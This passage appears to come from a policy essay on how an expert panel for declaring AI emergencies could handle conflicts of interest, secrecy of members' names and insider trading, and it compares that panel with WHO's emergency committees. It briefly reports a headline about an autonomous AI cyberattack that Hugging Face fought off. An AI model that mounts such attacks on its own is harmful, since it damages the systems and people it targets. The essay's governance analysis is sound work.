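Publishing the names and date of a meeting could encourage trading on advance knowledge, because investors would learn that a declaration is possible and some would contact members to find out more. But if the names were secret, nobody outside the panel could connect a suspicious trade with an expert. The panel should therefore ban members, advisers and staff from trading shares in AI, chip and cloud companies between their invitation and the announcement. It should give financial regulators a confidential list of everyone who knew about the meeting, and require members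 to report any approach from an investor. It could also announce its decisions at weekends, when most large stock exchanges are closed, unless the delay would put people at risk.

Delaying publication of members' names therefore seems justified only when particular people face a credible threat and the names are not already easy to guess. David Salisbury, who chaired WHO's vaccine advisers in 2009, made a similar distinction between bioterrorism and influenza. The delay should end after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless someone other than the official who chose the members renews it and gives reasons. During the delay, the panel could publish how many members it had, their fields and countries, and how many had each kind of tie.

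During the delay, outsiders couldn't report ties that a panel member had left off her form, so someone else would have to look for them. One solution is a small board, appointed before any emergency, whose members' names and interests are public. It might consist of a judge, an auditor and a specialist in research ethics, none with ties to a developer. The board would check every declaration against public records and could exclude a panel member. The official who convened the panel could not overrule the board.

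With such a board, three more people would know the secret names, and perhaps none of them would recognise an unusual tie in AI research. They could ask the roster's staff for technical help without revealing whose form they were checking. After the panel published its members' names, it should take comments for two weeks and reconsider its earlier advice if it learned of a serious conflict of interest.

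### Where the comparison with WHO fails

Under the IHR, states must tell WHO about some dangers before anyone knows how bad they are. They must report any case of smallpox, for example, and each country has a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. AI companies have much weaker reporting duties. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Even an independent panel could miss an emergency if nobody told it about such a theft.

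Companies would also play a different part in an AI emergency. In 2009, drug makers sold products that governments wanted for the emergency, and no one suspected them of having made the virus. An AI developer might cause the danger, be the main source of evidence about it and sell a remedy. A headline in Kahn's newsletter reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models got in the way. An expert with ties to that model's developer could have gained from advice to use it, even though the developer had no part in the attack.

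Some AI harms also lack the clear beginning that WHO's procedure depends on, so there is no obvious day on which to convene a committee. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They propose watching for an abnormal change in how common or severe such a harm is. A standing panel with fixed terms would suit this work. It would have more time than an emergency committee to check its members, but companies would also have more time to get to know them.

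A treaty gives WHO's Director-General the authority to declare a health emergency. Nobody has that authority for AI, and proposals differ on where it should come from. The World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the UN, while Altman proposed an American-led forum. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore (NUS) noted that Altman's article did not mention the UN. Until governments agree on who convenes the panel, an expert one side considers independent may seem to the other to represent its rival.
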